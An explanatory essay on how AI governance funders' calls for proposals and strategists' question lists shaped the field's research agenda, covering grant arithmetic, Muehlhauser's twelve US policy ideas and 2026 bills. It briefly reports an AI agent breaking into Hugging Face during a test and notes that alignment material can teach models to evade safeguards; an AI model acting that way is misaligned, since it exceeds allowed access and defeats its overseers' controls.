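# How funders' calls for proposals and strategists' question lists have set the agenda of AI governance research

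## What these calls and lists are, and who writes them

AI governance consists of the norms, policies, laws and institutions, in companies as well as governments, that shape how artificial intelligence affects society. Researchers ask, for example, who should pay when an AI system causes an accident, or how two rival states could each check that the other is keeping an agreement to limit the technology. Since about 2015, a small number of philanthropic funders, and strategists close to them, have published lists of questions they want answered and notices offering to pay for the work. Part of the field now uses these documents as research agendas, although most of the people who wrote them were trying to help a funder decide how to spend its money.

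The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that the couple chose not to hire their own foundation staff. They worked with GiveWell, an organisation that researches charities, to set up a separate project whose research and recommendations any donor could use. The grantmaker's view of what needs studying can therefore influence what other donors fund. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance (2024) told applicants that more than 20 other philanthropists might fund strong projects, though each gave far less to the cause than Open Philanthropy did.

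### The terms

These funders rarely try to cover all of AI governance. Their usual threshold is transformative AI, which Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Open Philanthropy's governance grants, defined in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) as software that changes the course of the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition depends on the software's effect rather than its intelligence, so a narrow system would qualify if the United States and Russia used it to automate parts of nuclear command and it caused an accidental nuclear war. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's staff put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, an estimate that Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), recall felt very bold at the time.

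A study of biased hiring software is AI governance by Muehlhauser's own definition, but the 2024 call was limited to work likely to have major relevance to global catastrophe, so anyone planning such a study would almost certainly have had to look for money elsewhere.

A request for proposals (RFP) is a public notice in which a funder describes what work it will pay for, who may apply and how it will choose among proposals. Applicants often begin with an expression of interest, a short application that the funder uses to decide who to invite to submit a full proposal. For its 2024 AI governance and policy RFP, Open Philanthropy advised applicants to spend no more than an hour on the expression of interest.

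Successful applicants may get a project grant, which pays for a named piece of work, or general support, which an organisation may spend on its own priorities. Open Philanthropy's *San José State University AI Research*, a page from its grants database, has an example of each: $39,000 for Professor Yan Zhang's research on AI forecasting and governance, and $600,000 over three years in general support for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. General support gives the recipient more say over the research agenda. GovAI's leaders could decide what to study with their $600,000, although the funder still chose which organisation got that freedom.

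A question list is a published set of research questions that its author thinks most worth answering, whether or not it comes with funding. Michael Aird's *A central directory for open research questions* (2020), which he kept up to date until late 2022, collects many such lists, including nineteen under AI policy, strategy and governance. These nineteen range from the 2017 agenda of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, to notes on projects for economists that Risto Uuk first made for his own use.

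### Who writes them

Most of the authors are grantmaking staff or strategists at research institutes, and some of the best known have been both. Muehlhauser published lists of possible studies in 2012 and 2014, before Open Philanthropy had started work on AI, and later became the person deciding which governance studies it would pay for. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and was still there when he published a list of his own, *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022). A newsletter from Open Philanthropy (2024) announced his move to Carnegie California, a think tank. By March 2026 he was working at Anthropic, the AI company that his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded, as reported in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). (Coefficient Giving is that outlet's main funder, which gives some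 idea of how small this world is.)

Institutes that publish question lists may also depend on the funder's grants. GovAI published a research agenda in 2018 and a set of research ideas in 2021, and Open Philanthropy recommended $2,537,600 over two years for GovAI to do governance research and train people to enter the field. A list that doesn't name the funder therefore isn't necessarily independent of it. But the grant doesn't prove that anyone at Open Philanthropy chose GovAI's questions, because two groups that read the same papers and worry about the same risks could write similar lists without either instructing the other.

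Some advisers stand between donors and applicants. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) describes serving three times as a recommender for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and then publishing his findings as a guide for other donors. He writes that he spent more than the required hours but still could not seriously investigate all the promising applications, so he fell back on heuristics. Advisers of this kind may be scarce. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a member of Coefficient Giving's staff wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and that most of this money was held up because very few people could find and vet projects. The staff member was recruiting for those jobs and had reason to stress the shortage. If this description is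 even roughly right, a few people's views on which problems matter will guide a great deal of spending.

Other organisations pass these documents on to readers who don't follow funders' websites. In February 2022 the career advisers at 80,000 Hours added a note to their *Research questions that could have a big social impact, organised by discipline*, pointing readers to Karnofsky's new list. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised a Coefficient Giving call to the university's researchers, alongside other grant opportunities.

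### From the first grants to autumn 2026

The main documents appeared in this order:

- 2015: Open Philanthropy began work on AI safety. At about that time Tuna and Moskovitz gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in California, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.
- 2016: Open Philanthropy published its definition of transformative AI and its forecast for 2036.
- 2017: Open Philanthropy published technical and philosophical questions that might affect its grantmaking.
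- 2018: GovAI published its research agenda.
- 2020: Aird wrote a list of "crucial questions" for Convergence Analysis, a research group; 80,000 Hours published its questions by discipline; Muehlhauser explained what Open Philanthropy was funding in AI governance and why.
- 2022: Karnofsky published his list.
- July 2024: Open Philanthropy invited expressions of interest in AI governance.
- 2025: Open Philanthropy put out a $40 million call for technical safety research, its *Request for Proposals* (2025).
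- Late 2025: the head of Coefficient Giving's governance team advertised for recruiters in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025).
- January 2026: Coefficient Giving closed the governance call. Its staff explained in the final version of the *Request for Proposals* that they would put more of their time into identifying gaps themselves.
- June 2026: Coefficient Giving offered $10–30 million for work on what transformative AI will do to health and wellbeing, with particular attention to poorer countries.
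- September 2026: Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found AI safety organisations, in a year when it expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety, as it reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).
- Autumn 2026: two other funders, Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million for work on countries other than the US and China in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), with a deadline of 23 October.
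- November 2026: Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, published questions about the grantmaking itself, which he had written for a strategy summit the month before.

These documents are mostly lists of questions up to 2022 and mostly offers of funding after that. By the end of the sequence, the funder was looking for people to run organisations.

### Agendas by another name

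Institutes publish research agendas to announce what they plan to study, while funders publish calls for proposals to find work worth paying for. A call can still serve as an agenda. Open Philanthropy's 2024 call listed six subjects: technical AI governance, policy development, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis of threats. Applicants could propose exceptional work on other subjects, but all proposals had to bear on catastrophic risk. The staff included suggested readings and examples of papers they might have funded. They said that familiarity with the thinking behind their grants would probably improve an applicant's chances, though they expected many strong applicants to disagree with them. A doctoral student looking for a thesis topic can use the call as a guide to the field without applying for a grant.

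The 2017 list's title presents its questions as ones that might affect Open Philanthropy's own grantmaking, so its first use was to help staff make decisions. Aird then included it in his directory for people choosing what to research, and Pablo Stafforini included it in *The most important questions and problems*, where readers find it as a set of suggested topics. Convergence Analysis was more open about its list serving both purposes. It introduced the list as an aid to thought, "a kind of research agenda" and a structured reading list, and the opening question was how best to direct the attention, talent and funding then flowing into reducing existential risk.

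A call or question list becomes an agenda in practice only if someone chooses a different topic because of it. The reason for that choice also matters.

### Selection, inducement and persuasion

A funder can get a field to work on its questions by selection, inducement or persuasion. The example of an invented legal scholar, Nadia Brandt, can illustrate how these methods differ.

Funders can change a field through selection, which means paying people who already do the work. Brandt writes about who should be liable when an advanced AI system causes a disaster. She sees liability named in a call, applies, wins a grant and hires two assistants. Her topic stays the same, but the field changes because there is now more published work on AI disasters, and because a colleague who studies hiring software and has no grant takes on extra teaching and writes less. If this goes on for ten years, researchers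 in the field can appear to have changed their minds even though none of them did.

Inducement means getting someone to change topic for money. Suppose Brandt studies faulty medical devices and would rather continue. Her research budget has run out, and a grant from the call would let her keep her assistants. She proposes a study of AI disasters, does two years of honest work on it, and returns to medical devices when the grant ends.

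In persuasion, a researcher changes her subject because of the reasons she is given. Brandt, still a specialist in medical devices, reads Karnofsky's list and follows up the arguments behind it. She decides that AI systems may be much harder to control than she had assumed, and that her training is useful. She changes her subject without applying for anything, and would keep the new one even if every funder turned her down.

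A rough way to tell selection, inducement and persuasion apart is to ask what Brandt would do if the funding ended. She would keep her topic but get less done under selection, return to her old topic under inducement, and stay with the new one under persuasion. The test is hard to apply while a grant lasts because inducement and persuasion look the same from outside. In both cases, her publications cover a new subject and acknowledge the funder. Her work after the last payment is better evidence.

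Agreement between a funder and its grantees is weak evidence for any of this. If applicants who know the funder's outlook have better odds, grantees will tend to share that outlook even if no grant ever changed anyone's mind. Berger and Oehlsen say they funded many people who disagreed with one another about the risks and the remedies, and they mention an essay contest whose top prize went to a paper that strongly challenged their own thinking. This is the funder's account of itself, and one prize is limited evidence, but it does show that researchers can also persuade their funders.

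Real documents also combine offers of funding with arguments that may persuade applicants. Before its subject headings, the 2024 call makes the case that AI could cause catastrophic harm, perhaps within 15 years. Its suggested readings include Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* series, from which his 2022 list takes its title. Coefficient Giving's 2025 technical call likewise opens with a case for taking transformative AI seriously, and Astralis and Macroscopic explain why middle powers matter before they describe the projects they want.

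Lists can carry an implied promise of support. Karnofsky wrote that good answers to his questions could help funders spend far more money productively. He hoped to explore support or prizes from Open Philanthropy for people who tried to answer them, and he asked to hear from anyone who had spent a productive day on a question and needed help to free up four weeks. Someone who took up one of his questions in 2022 might have found the reasoning sound or seen where the next grants were likely to go. Many probably had both reasons and could not have said which was decisive.

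## Why a funder pays for research before it backs a policy

Karnofsky told readers of his 2022 list that good answers would help funders spend far more money productively. A funder worried about AI could instead pay people to campaign for a promising law without waiting for answers. Open Philanthropy did little of this in its early years of AI governance grants, because its staff often couldn't tell whether a given law would make a catastrophe more or less likely.

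Muehlhauser began his 2020 account of those grants with a case in which paying for research did lead to a valuable law. The Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons when it began to break up in 1991. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, funded a task force on the problem, and Ash Carter and others wrote it a report on controlling the arsenal. They presented their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who later that year introduced a bill Carter had helped draft. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

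Muehlhauser used the story only to show that technology governance can do a lot of good, and it differs from AI governance in an important way. Few people can have doubted that guarding those warheads would make the world safer, so Carter's team could go straight to working out how to do it. A funder of AI governance usually has to find out first whether a policy would make the world safer.

### When success could do harm

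A grant can help bring about something achievable now, such as a licensing law, in the hope of improving AI's long-run outcome, which a grant can't secure directly. Muehlhauser calls this an intermediate goal and gives two examples that could help or harm. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster AI development might help if economic growth made politics less zero-sum, but it would also leave less time to prepare technical and legal safeguards.

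He calls this problem sign uncertainty, because the funder doesn't know whether the result would be positive or negative, and could get exactly what it paid for and regret it. A funder backing a campaign for a bill that will probably fail has a different problem, since it knows what it wants but is unlikely to get it.

In a footnote to the 2020 account, Muehlhauser shows how much this matters to the value of a grant by comparing two $1 million grants, measuring their effects in units of some social benefit.

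| | Value | Grant that can only fail | Grant that can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no effect | 0 | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of a large benefit | +100 | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of a large harm | −100 | 0% | 20% |
| Expected value | | 40 units | 20 units |
| Cost per unit | | $25,000 | $50,000 |

Both grants have the same chance of doing great good, but the second also has half that chance of doing great harm, so each unit of expected net benefit costs twice as much as it does with the first. If the chance of harm rose to 40%, the second grant's expected value would be zero.

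Open Philanthropy practised "hits-based giving", accepting many failures for the sake of an occasional large success. As the arithmetic shows, this approach works better when failed grants achieve nothing than when they backfire. Staff also wanted each dollar to do at least a certain amount of good. If they had set the threshold at $30,000 per unit of good, the first grant would have qualified and the second would not. Muehlhauser wrote that uncertainty about whether pursuing a goal would do good or harm often pushed it below the threshold, and that he met this uncertainty more often in governance than in grants for technical work on making AI systems do what their designers want.

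### What an answer is worth

Research can raise the value of a grant by settling the sign before the funder commits. Consider an invented goal, a law requiring a licence to train the largest AI models. The funder thinks there is a 55% chance that the law would do 100 units of good and a 45% chance that it would do 80 units of harm. If it backs the law without finding out more, the expected value is:

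0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 80 = 55 − 36 = 19 units

Now suppose that researchers can first tell the funder for certain which it is. If the law is good, the funder backs it. If the law is harmful, the funder does nothing and loses nothing:

0.55 × 100 + 0.45 × 0 = 55 units

The answer is worth the difference, 36 units, which is exactly the harm that the funder would have expected to do by acting blind.

An answer is worth most when the funder is unsure whether to back the law. If the chance that the law is good were 95%, knowing for certain would add only 4 units, because backing it would almost always be right anyway. If the chance were 40%, backing the law would have an expected value of −8, so the funder wouldn't back it. Knowing for certain would then add 40 units, because the funder would back the law if it turned out to be good. A funder that follows this reasoning will commission research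 on the policies it finds hardest to judge, which may not be the ones it likes best or the ones that affect the most people.

Real answers are less reliable than this. Suppose the researchers are right 80% of the time, whether the law is good or harmful. The funder would then back the law in 80% of the cases where it is good, for a gain of 44 units, and in 20% of the cases where it is harmful, for a loss of 7.2. The total is 36.8 units, so the research adds 17.8, about half the value of a certain answer. If the researchers were right less than about 60% of the time, the funder would do best to back the law whatever they concluded, so the research would add nothing.

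Delay also reduces the value of research. If the 80%-reliable answer takes so long that there is an even chance of Congress moving on, waiting for it is worth 18.4 units, slightly less than the 19 units from acting without the research.

The calculation so far leaves out what else the grant money could buy. If the funder can buy a unit of benefit elsewhere for $25,000, spending $1 million on the campaign means giving up 40 units, and no sensible funder would do that for an expected 19. But if research establishes for certain that the law is good, backing the campaign gains the funder 60 units more than it would have got elsewhere. The chance of that finding is 55%, so the research is worth 33 units, or $825,000. Including the cost of the grant makes backing the campaign without research look much worse, but it hardly changes how much the funder should pay for the research.

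The percentages are guesses, and two careful people could put the chance that a licensing law helps at 30% and 70%. An answer may hold for one version of a law and fail for another with different exemptions. Answers can also become outdated. Caleb Watney, who joined Coefficient Giving as head of public policy in 2026, gives an example from technical safety in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026). Two or three years earlier, the consensus was that developers should train models on alignment research so that the models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that they shouldn't, because this material can also teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes. However, one good answer can guide many grants by many donors, so its total value may be far higher than its value to the funder that paid for it.

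### Why the answers didn't come

Muehlhauser had no list of approved goals in 2020 because, he explained, staff's expectations about the effects of different goals were still changing a great deal. He listed 37 grants since 2015 that aimed at least partly at AI governance, 17 of them from 2020. Some paid for research into how AI might develop and which goals would help. Others supported the few goals that staff had come to trust, such as better methods for checking that advanced systems are safe. Much of the rest went to training people and advising governments, including a seminar series for congressional staff at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. These grants let Open Philanthropy spend money before it had answers, since a trained adviser may be useful however the open questions are settled.

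Open Philanthropy couldn't spend as fast as it wanted to, and in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser blamed three bottlenecks. Longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a leading moral priority, motivated Open Philanthropy's AI grants at the time.

The first bottleneck was a shortage of people who shared this view. Muehlhauser combined a survey of effective altruists (members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good) with an estimate of the movement's size, and estimated that there were a few thousand such people. Far fewer had the skills to work on AI governance. As a result, most of the governance money went to people who, as far as he knew, weren't sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it.

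The second bottleneck was that Open Philanthropy lacked what Muehlhauser called strategic clarity, or well-founded knowledge of which intermediate goals are worth pursuing. If it had known which goals to support, it could have funded anyone who pursued them well, and the first bottleneck would have mattered less. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field and found very little consensus. They disagreed even on whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk of human extinction. He suspected there was less agreement than a few years before, perhaps because there were more veterans and so more opinions. He did not think a funder needed consensus before acting, but he took the disagreement as a sign that the underlying questions were hard.

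The obvious remedy was to pay outside experts to study those questions, but the third bottleneck made this hard. Muehlhauser found it difficult to define research projects that would help Open Philanthropy choose its goals if the researchers didn't share its outlook. Sometimes this was because the research might reveal something dangerous, but more often it was because people with different concerns approached the same question from different angles.

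To see what he meant, suppose a funder asks Nadia Brandt, the invented legal scholar, whether courts should hold AI developers strictly liable for the harm their systems cause, meaning liable even when nobody was careless. As a specialist in medical devices, she would study whether victims get compensation, what the lawsuits cost and whether manufacturers withdraw useful products. The funder mainly wants to know about a disaster so large that the developer would go bankrupt before paying for more than a fraction of it. The threat of a lawsuit may do little to prevent that kind of disaster, since a company can't lose more than it has. Brandt could write an excellent report on liability without answering the funder's question. The funder could ask her a narrower question, but to write a good one it would need to have worked out much of the strategy already.

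The bottlenecks therefore reinforced one another. Few longtermists were available to do the research, and Open Philanthropy couldn't easily hand it to anyone else. Without the research, Open Philanthropy couldn't tell which of the many other people working on AI policy to support.

Muehlhauser warned readers that several people, including himself, had tried for years to provide strategic clarity without obvious success. One reader replied that his experience was the reverse. When he asked people at GovAI and several similar institutes about gaps in research, they repeatedly told him that nobody was doing this work. He had seen almost none of the methods that long-term planners use in other fields, such as comparing scenarios or rehearsing decisions in tabletop exercises. He also thought it was fairly easy to name a sound goal, such as equipping officials to make good decisions when AI becomes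 critical.

Muehlhauser answered that a fair amount of work had been done but not published, and that it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already lean towards its conclusions. People didn't even agree on the reader's goal, although some critics thought it unimportant rather than harmful. This explains the disagreement but also supports the reader's complaint, because outsiders can't correct or build on work they can't see, and a funder has little reason to trust an answer that persuades only those who already believed it.

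### Asking the people most likely to know

Open Philanthropy then commissioned a survey from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that does research for funders. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 replied. The researchers had reason to think everyone they contacted knew about longtermist AI governance. Respondents rated 53 possible intermediate goals and could suggest others. The researchers also asked them how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was, when they expected transformative AI, and what their "theory of victory" was, meaning their main plan for how humanity could get through the arrival of such AI with lasting good results.

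Respondents rated how they would feel about funding going to each of the 53 goals. That is close to the decision a grantmaker has to make, but the ratings don't isolate whether respondents think a goal would do good or harm. Someone who gives a goal a low rating may think it harmful, or may only think it useless or already well funded.

The survey's public announcement doesn't include the degree of agreement among respondents, the finding most relevant to Muehlhauser's second bottleneck. Michael Aird, who had compiled the 2020 directory, and Max Räuker announced the survey in March 2023 as MichaelA and MaxRa (2023). They put the summary of results in an online folder that people had to ask to see, with a policy on what readers could share. Aird approved every request, usually within a day. In July 2023 he opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because his view of the risks and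 benefits had changed, but he kept the sharing policy. The survey may have made things clearer for Open Philanthropy, but other researchers couldn't freely cite it in public argument.

Readers could use *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* as a question list, and some did. In a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, a reader new to the field called it a valuable compilation of ideas. One of the survey team replied that two training programmes had put it on their reading lists. He added that the team had carried out the survey just before the release of ChatGPT opened up political opportunities, so the list of goals would seem to have odd omissions.

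Experts can agree on narrower matters. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey* (2023), asked 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety and governance practices for companies building highly general AI. The practices included assessing risks before release and letting outsiders audit models. On average, 85.2% agreed that companies should adopt a given practice. Experts can agree much more easily that a company should test its product than on what would happen worldwide if one government made the test compulsory. Only the second kind of question involves much uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm.

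### Twelve ideas for US policy

On 17 April 2023, a month after the survey came out, Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, published the kind of list he had lacked in 2020. He guessed that these policies would reduce existential risk on balance:

1. Control exports of the most capable AI models, and restrict some remote access to them.
2. Require security features on cutting-edge chips, for example to verify that buyers obey export rules or to shut the chips down in an emergency.
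3. Track those chips, and require a licence to assemble large clusters of them.
4. Require a licence to develop frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day.
5. Require developers to protect frontier models against theft and leaks.
6. Require safety tests of frontier models, some of them by an independent auditor.
7. Fund particular kinds of research on alignment, on how models work internally and on how to evaluate them.
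8. Fund research on defensive information security.
9. Create a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that AI companies can work together on safety and security.
10. Require companies to report certain AI incidents, as airlines must.
11. Clarify developers' liability for concrete harms, especially physical and financial ones.
12. Create ways to shut down large clusters and training runs quickly.

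He added several caveats to the list. He wrote that the opinions were his own, not Open Philanthropy's, and that he might easily change them. None of the policies had received enough scrutiny, he said, and any of them could prove harmful on balance even if he was right about the overall situation. As far as he knew, nobody had worked them out in enough detail for a government to adopt them immediately. He also disclosed that he sat on the board of Anthropic, without pay or shares. Anthropic develops frontier models, so at least half of the policies would regulate a company he helped govern.

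Muehlhauser offered little evidence and said that the post shouldn't convince anyone. He relied on Karnofsky's essays for the general picture and referred readers to the Rethink Priorities survey for more on intermediate goals. He gave specific sources for a few ideas, such as a report on a fire at a Strasbourg data centre, where the lack of an off switch had made the damage worse. The day after publication, he added an argument for ambitious regulation, which was that half the experts on the technology saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The wording in Lizka (2023), *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*, a copy posted on 19 April, is "50% of the experts". The version on Open Philanthropy's site has since been changed to half of the "survey-responding" experts. This is a weaker claim, because people who worry about AI may be more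 willing to answer a survey about its dangers.

So by April 2023, research had not removed the uncertainty about whether pursuing a goal would do good or harm. Muehlhauser wrote that much had changed in two years and that, after recent advances in AI, many people were asking him for policy ideas. In the invented licensing law example, this means the loss from delay had grown. A grantmaker who waits for a certain answer may deliver it after officials have stopped looking for proposals, so a goal worth 19 units on a guess begins to look acceptable.

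Analysis had changed his mind about whether at least one policy would do good or harm. In a footnote on policies he had left out, he wrote that a year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and AI research. After recent analyses he thought, without much confidence, that the subsidies would do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. More analysis could change his mind again. He also left out a national computing service for researchers, which he thought would enable more people to train dangerous models. Both policies are easy to support if the aim is American competitiveness, so doing research before advocacy may have kept money away from a policy he had come to suspect was harmful.

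The economist Tyler Cowen criticized the list in comments that a reader copied under Lizka's post. He accepted some of the ideas if officials applied them liberally, but he read the chip security proposal as a plan for total surveillance of computers and expected it to drive activity underground. He objected to making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable for its misuse, and he complained that nobody had modelled the fears behind the list. He also asked why someone so worried would propose new rules and leave existing government support for AI alone. In the footnote on subsidies, Muehlhauser opposed new support but did not call for an end to existing support, so it answers Cowen only in part. Another reader asked whether Open Philanthropy planned to publish its reasoning. Publishing it would have helped with Cowen's objections, which depend on how strict each rule would be and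 who would apply it.

### The ideas at the end of 2026

Several of the federal bills and drafts described here resemble Muehlhauser's ideas, though none had become law by early December 2026. The resemblance doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy's research or money produced the bills and drafts. Muehlhauser said that none of his twelve ideas was original to him.

The ideas about chips have come closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, 2026). On 3 December, the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act and two other measures against Chinese access to advanced chips to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves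 closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, 2026). Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act is narrower than what Muehlhauser proposed. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a critic who claims no legal expertise, quotes a March 2026 committee version of the bill. That version applies to exported chips and accepts periodic inspections of the buyer's site as a security mechanism, so a chipmaker might comply without building anything into the chip. Muehlhauser's proposed licence for large clusters does not appear in these accounts of the bill.

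Research may have contributed here by helping to make a proposal available. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University since 2019, and in 2021 Muehlhauser named its studies of the semiconductor supply chain among the most informative work he had read. In September 2026 CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, which assessed whether checks on a chip's location would work and justify their cost. But the immediate push came from a scandal over the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, credit it with prompting Congress to seek tighter controls. The scandal, which no researcher had planned for, added to the pressure on Congress to pass the proposal.

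Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to keep the ability to stop their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill covers systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach that prompted the bill began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

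Several competing drafts, including one by Anthropic, cover safety testing and incident reports. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's draft, which would require tests, regular reviews by registered outside evaluators and incident reports to the Department of Commerce. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from one of three specified causes. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators also want a power to block unsafe models, along with a duty of care for AI companies. The duty of care is relevant to Muehlhauser's idea about liability.

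Representative Pramila Jayapal supports licensing AI companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, not yet a bill, under which every AI company would need a federal charter and high-risk systems would need approval before release. Her plan would also put union representatives on company boards and bar AI companies from owning search engines, so a licensing law could be very different from the one a funder had in mind.

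Some of the other ideas have made less visible progress. Watney wrote in July 2026 that uncertainty about antitrust law could still prevent AI companies from coordinating on safety. He also wanted more money for the federal centre that evaluates AI models, and an independent body to investigate AI accidents the way another agency investigates plane crashes.

The new drafts also raise sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether a policy would reduce or increase risk. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on oversight of frontier models, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill grew out of a draft that would have overridden state rules for three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that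 the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A federal audit requirement could reduce risk where no state has one and increase it where a stricter state rule would disappear. One of the bill's sponsors proposed in November to let more protective state laws stand, but she had not yet published new text. A funder deciding in 2026 whether to support "testing and evaluation requirements" would need to know which version it was supporting.

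### Policies that depend less on the answer

Advisers and grantmakers have also looked for policies that would be worth having under many assumptions. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) applies five tests to each proposal. The proposal should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should have only minor drawbacks, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never learns to automate AI research. It shouldn't put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and it shouldn't create a regulator that others are likely to misuse. The fourth test addresses Muehlhauser's 2020 worry that regulation would help countries with lower standards.

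Watney takes a similar approach at Coefficient Giving. He favours policies that keep options open and look good across many possible futures. His clearest example is the federal evaluation centre, which he thinks would cost about $84 million a year and have essentially no downside.

Choosing policies that are probably good in most futures reduces the need for answers but doesn't remove it. Somebody still has to judge whether a regulator is likely to be misused, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about that too. But for such a policy, a funder gains little from another study of whether it would do more good than harm, and more from someone who can draft the legislation. Watney wants these proposals ready "on the shelf" before a crisis makes Congress look for them, since nobody can predict when that will be.

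## Published lists of questions, and who took them up

A funder can't rely on policies that look good across many futures to decide whether to help slow AI development, or which country or company it should hope will lead. Those decisions depend on questions it still has to answer, and the cheapest way to look for answers is to publish the questions. Holden Karnofsky did so in February 2022 with *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*. He was at one time Open Philanthropy's chief executive, according to the editor's note on his *Worldview Diversification* (2016), so readers could also treat his list as a guide to what a very large funder wanted to know.

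### What "actionable" means

Karnofsky called his questions actionable, meaning that somebody could act on the answers, usually by spending money or directing talented people to a task. But he also called most of the questions vague, open-ended and intimidating.

His example was the difficulty of alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend. If there were good arguments that alignment will be very hard, funders could pay to spread them and to promote cooperation between developers. Funders with good arguments that it won't be very hard could instead pay to speed up the countries or companies most likely to use AI wisely. Each programme could absorb a great deal of money, but each could undo some of the other's work, so a funder that doesn't know how hard alignment will be has reason to hold back from both.

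Open Philanthropy's 2017 *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect our Grantmaking* deals partly with how to compare grants that do different kinds of good. GiveWell, for instance, converted gains in health and income into lives saved, using its staff's median judgement of how an extra year of healthy life compares with the death of a young child. A better answer could change which of two charities came out ahead. This was a more modest use for answers than Karnofsky's, since he mostly wanted them to give funders something new to support.

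This meaning of "actionable" favours funders. A court may badly need to know who should pay when an AI system causes an accident, but the answer might not change how longtermist funders spend their money. Karnofsky expected some answers to help AI companies and governments directly, and one to help people with different moral views trust each other, but he usually judged an answer by what it would allow funders to do. He asked only for well-argued best guesses, but even a best guess affects funding only if it convinces the people who control the money. According to Muehlhauser, earlier private work on strategy had usually failed to convince them.

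### The eleven questions

Four of the questions concern alignment. Karnofsky asked how hard it will be, which experimental results would show this, which well-defined research projects are most likely to help, and what result would deserve a $1 billion prize. He wanted people to understand the competing approaches well enough to say where money and talent should go, rather than to do alignment research as such. He thought a talented generalist with no background in AI could become one of the 25 most broadly knowledgeable people on alignment within a year. In an appendix, he warned that a large prize would by design divert people from their existing work to whatever funders promoted, and that it would be unfortunate to realize soon afterwards that a different prize would have been better.

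Another four questions concern strategy. The most philosophical is how to compare possible long-run outcomes: a nearly ideal future, one nearly as bad as possible, a world run by AI with the wrong goals, and various middling worlds. Most of the thinking Karnofsky had seen on this came from people wholly committed to one ethical system, who attributed disagreement to different goals. He hoped someone could find a set of valuations that people with different values would all benefit from acting on.

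He also asked about the medium run, including how much better or worse it would be if one country or company developed transformative AI before another, or if it arrived five years later. Muehlhauser had found little agreement on intermediate goals of this kind, and Open Philanthropy's own staff were already studying them. A team led by Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith had built a rough spreadsheet that estimated each country's chance of getting a decisive lead, how various interventions would change that chance, and what might follow. Karnofsky thought people would be right to mock the model if Open Philanthropy relied on it for high-stakes decisions. The team was using it to find conclusions that held up under many different assumptions, and assumptions that deserved more study. The list grew out of this kind of internal work, and the published appendix still contains a drafting note after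 this question's sub-questions, "luke add more?", presumably meant for Muehlhauser.

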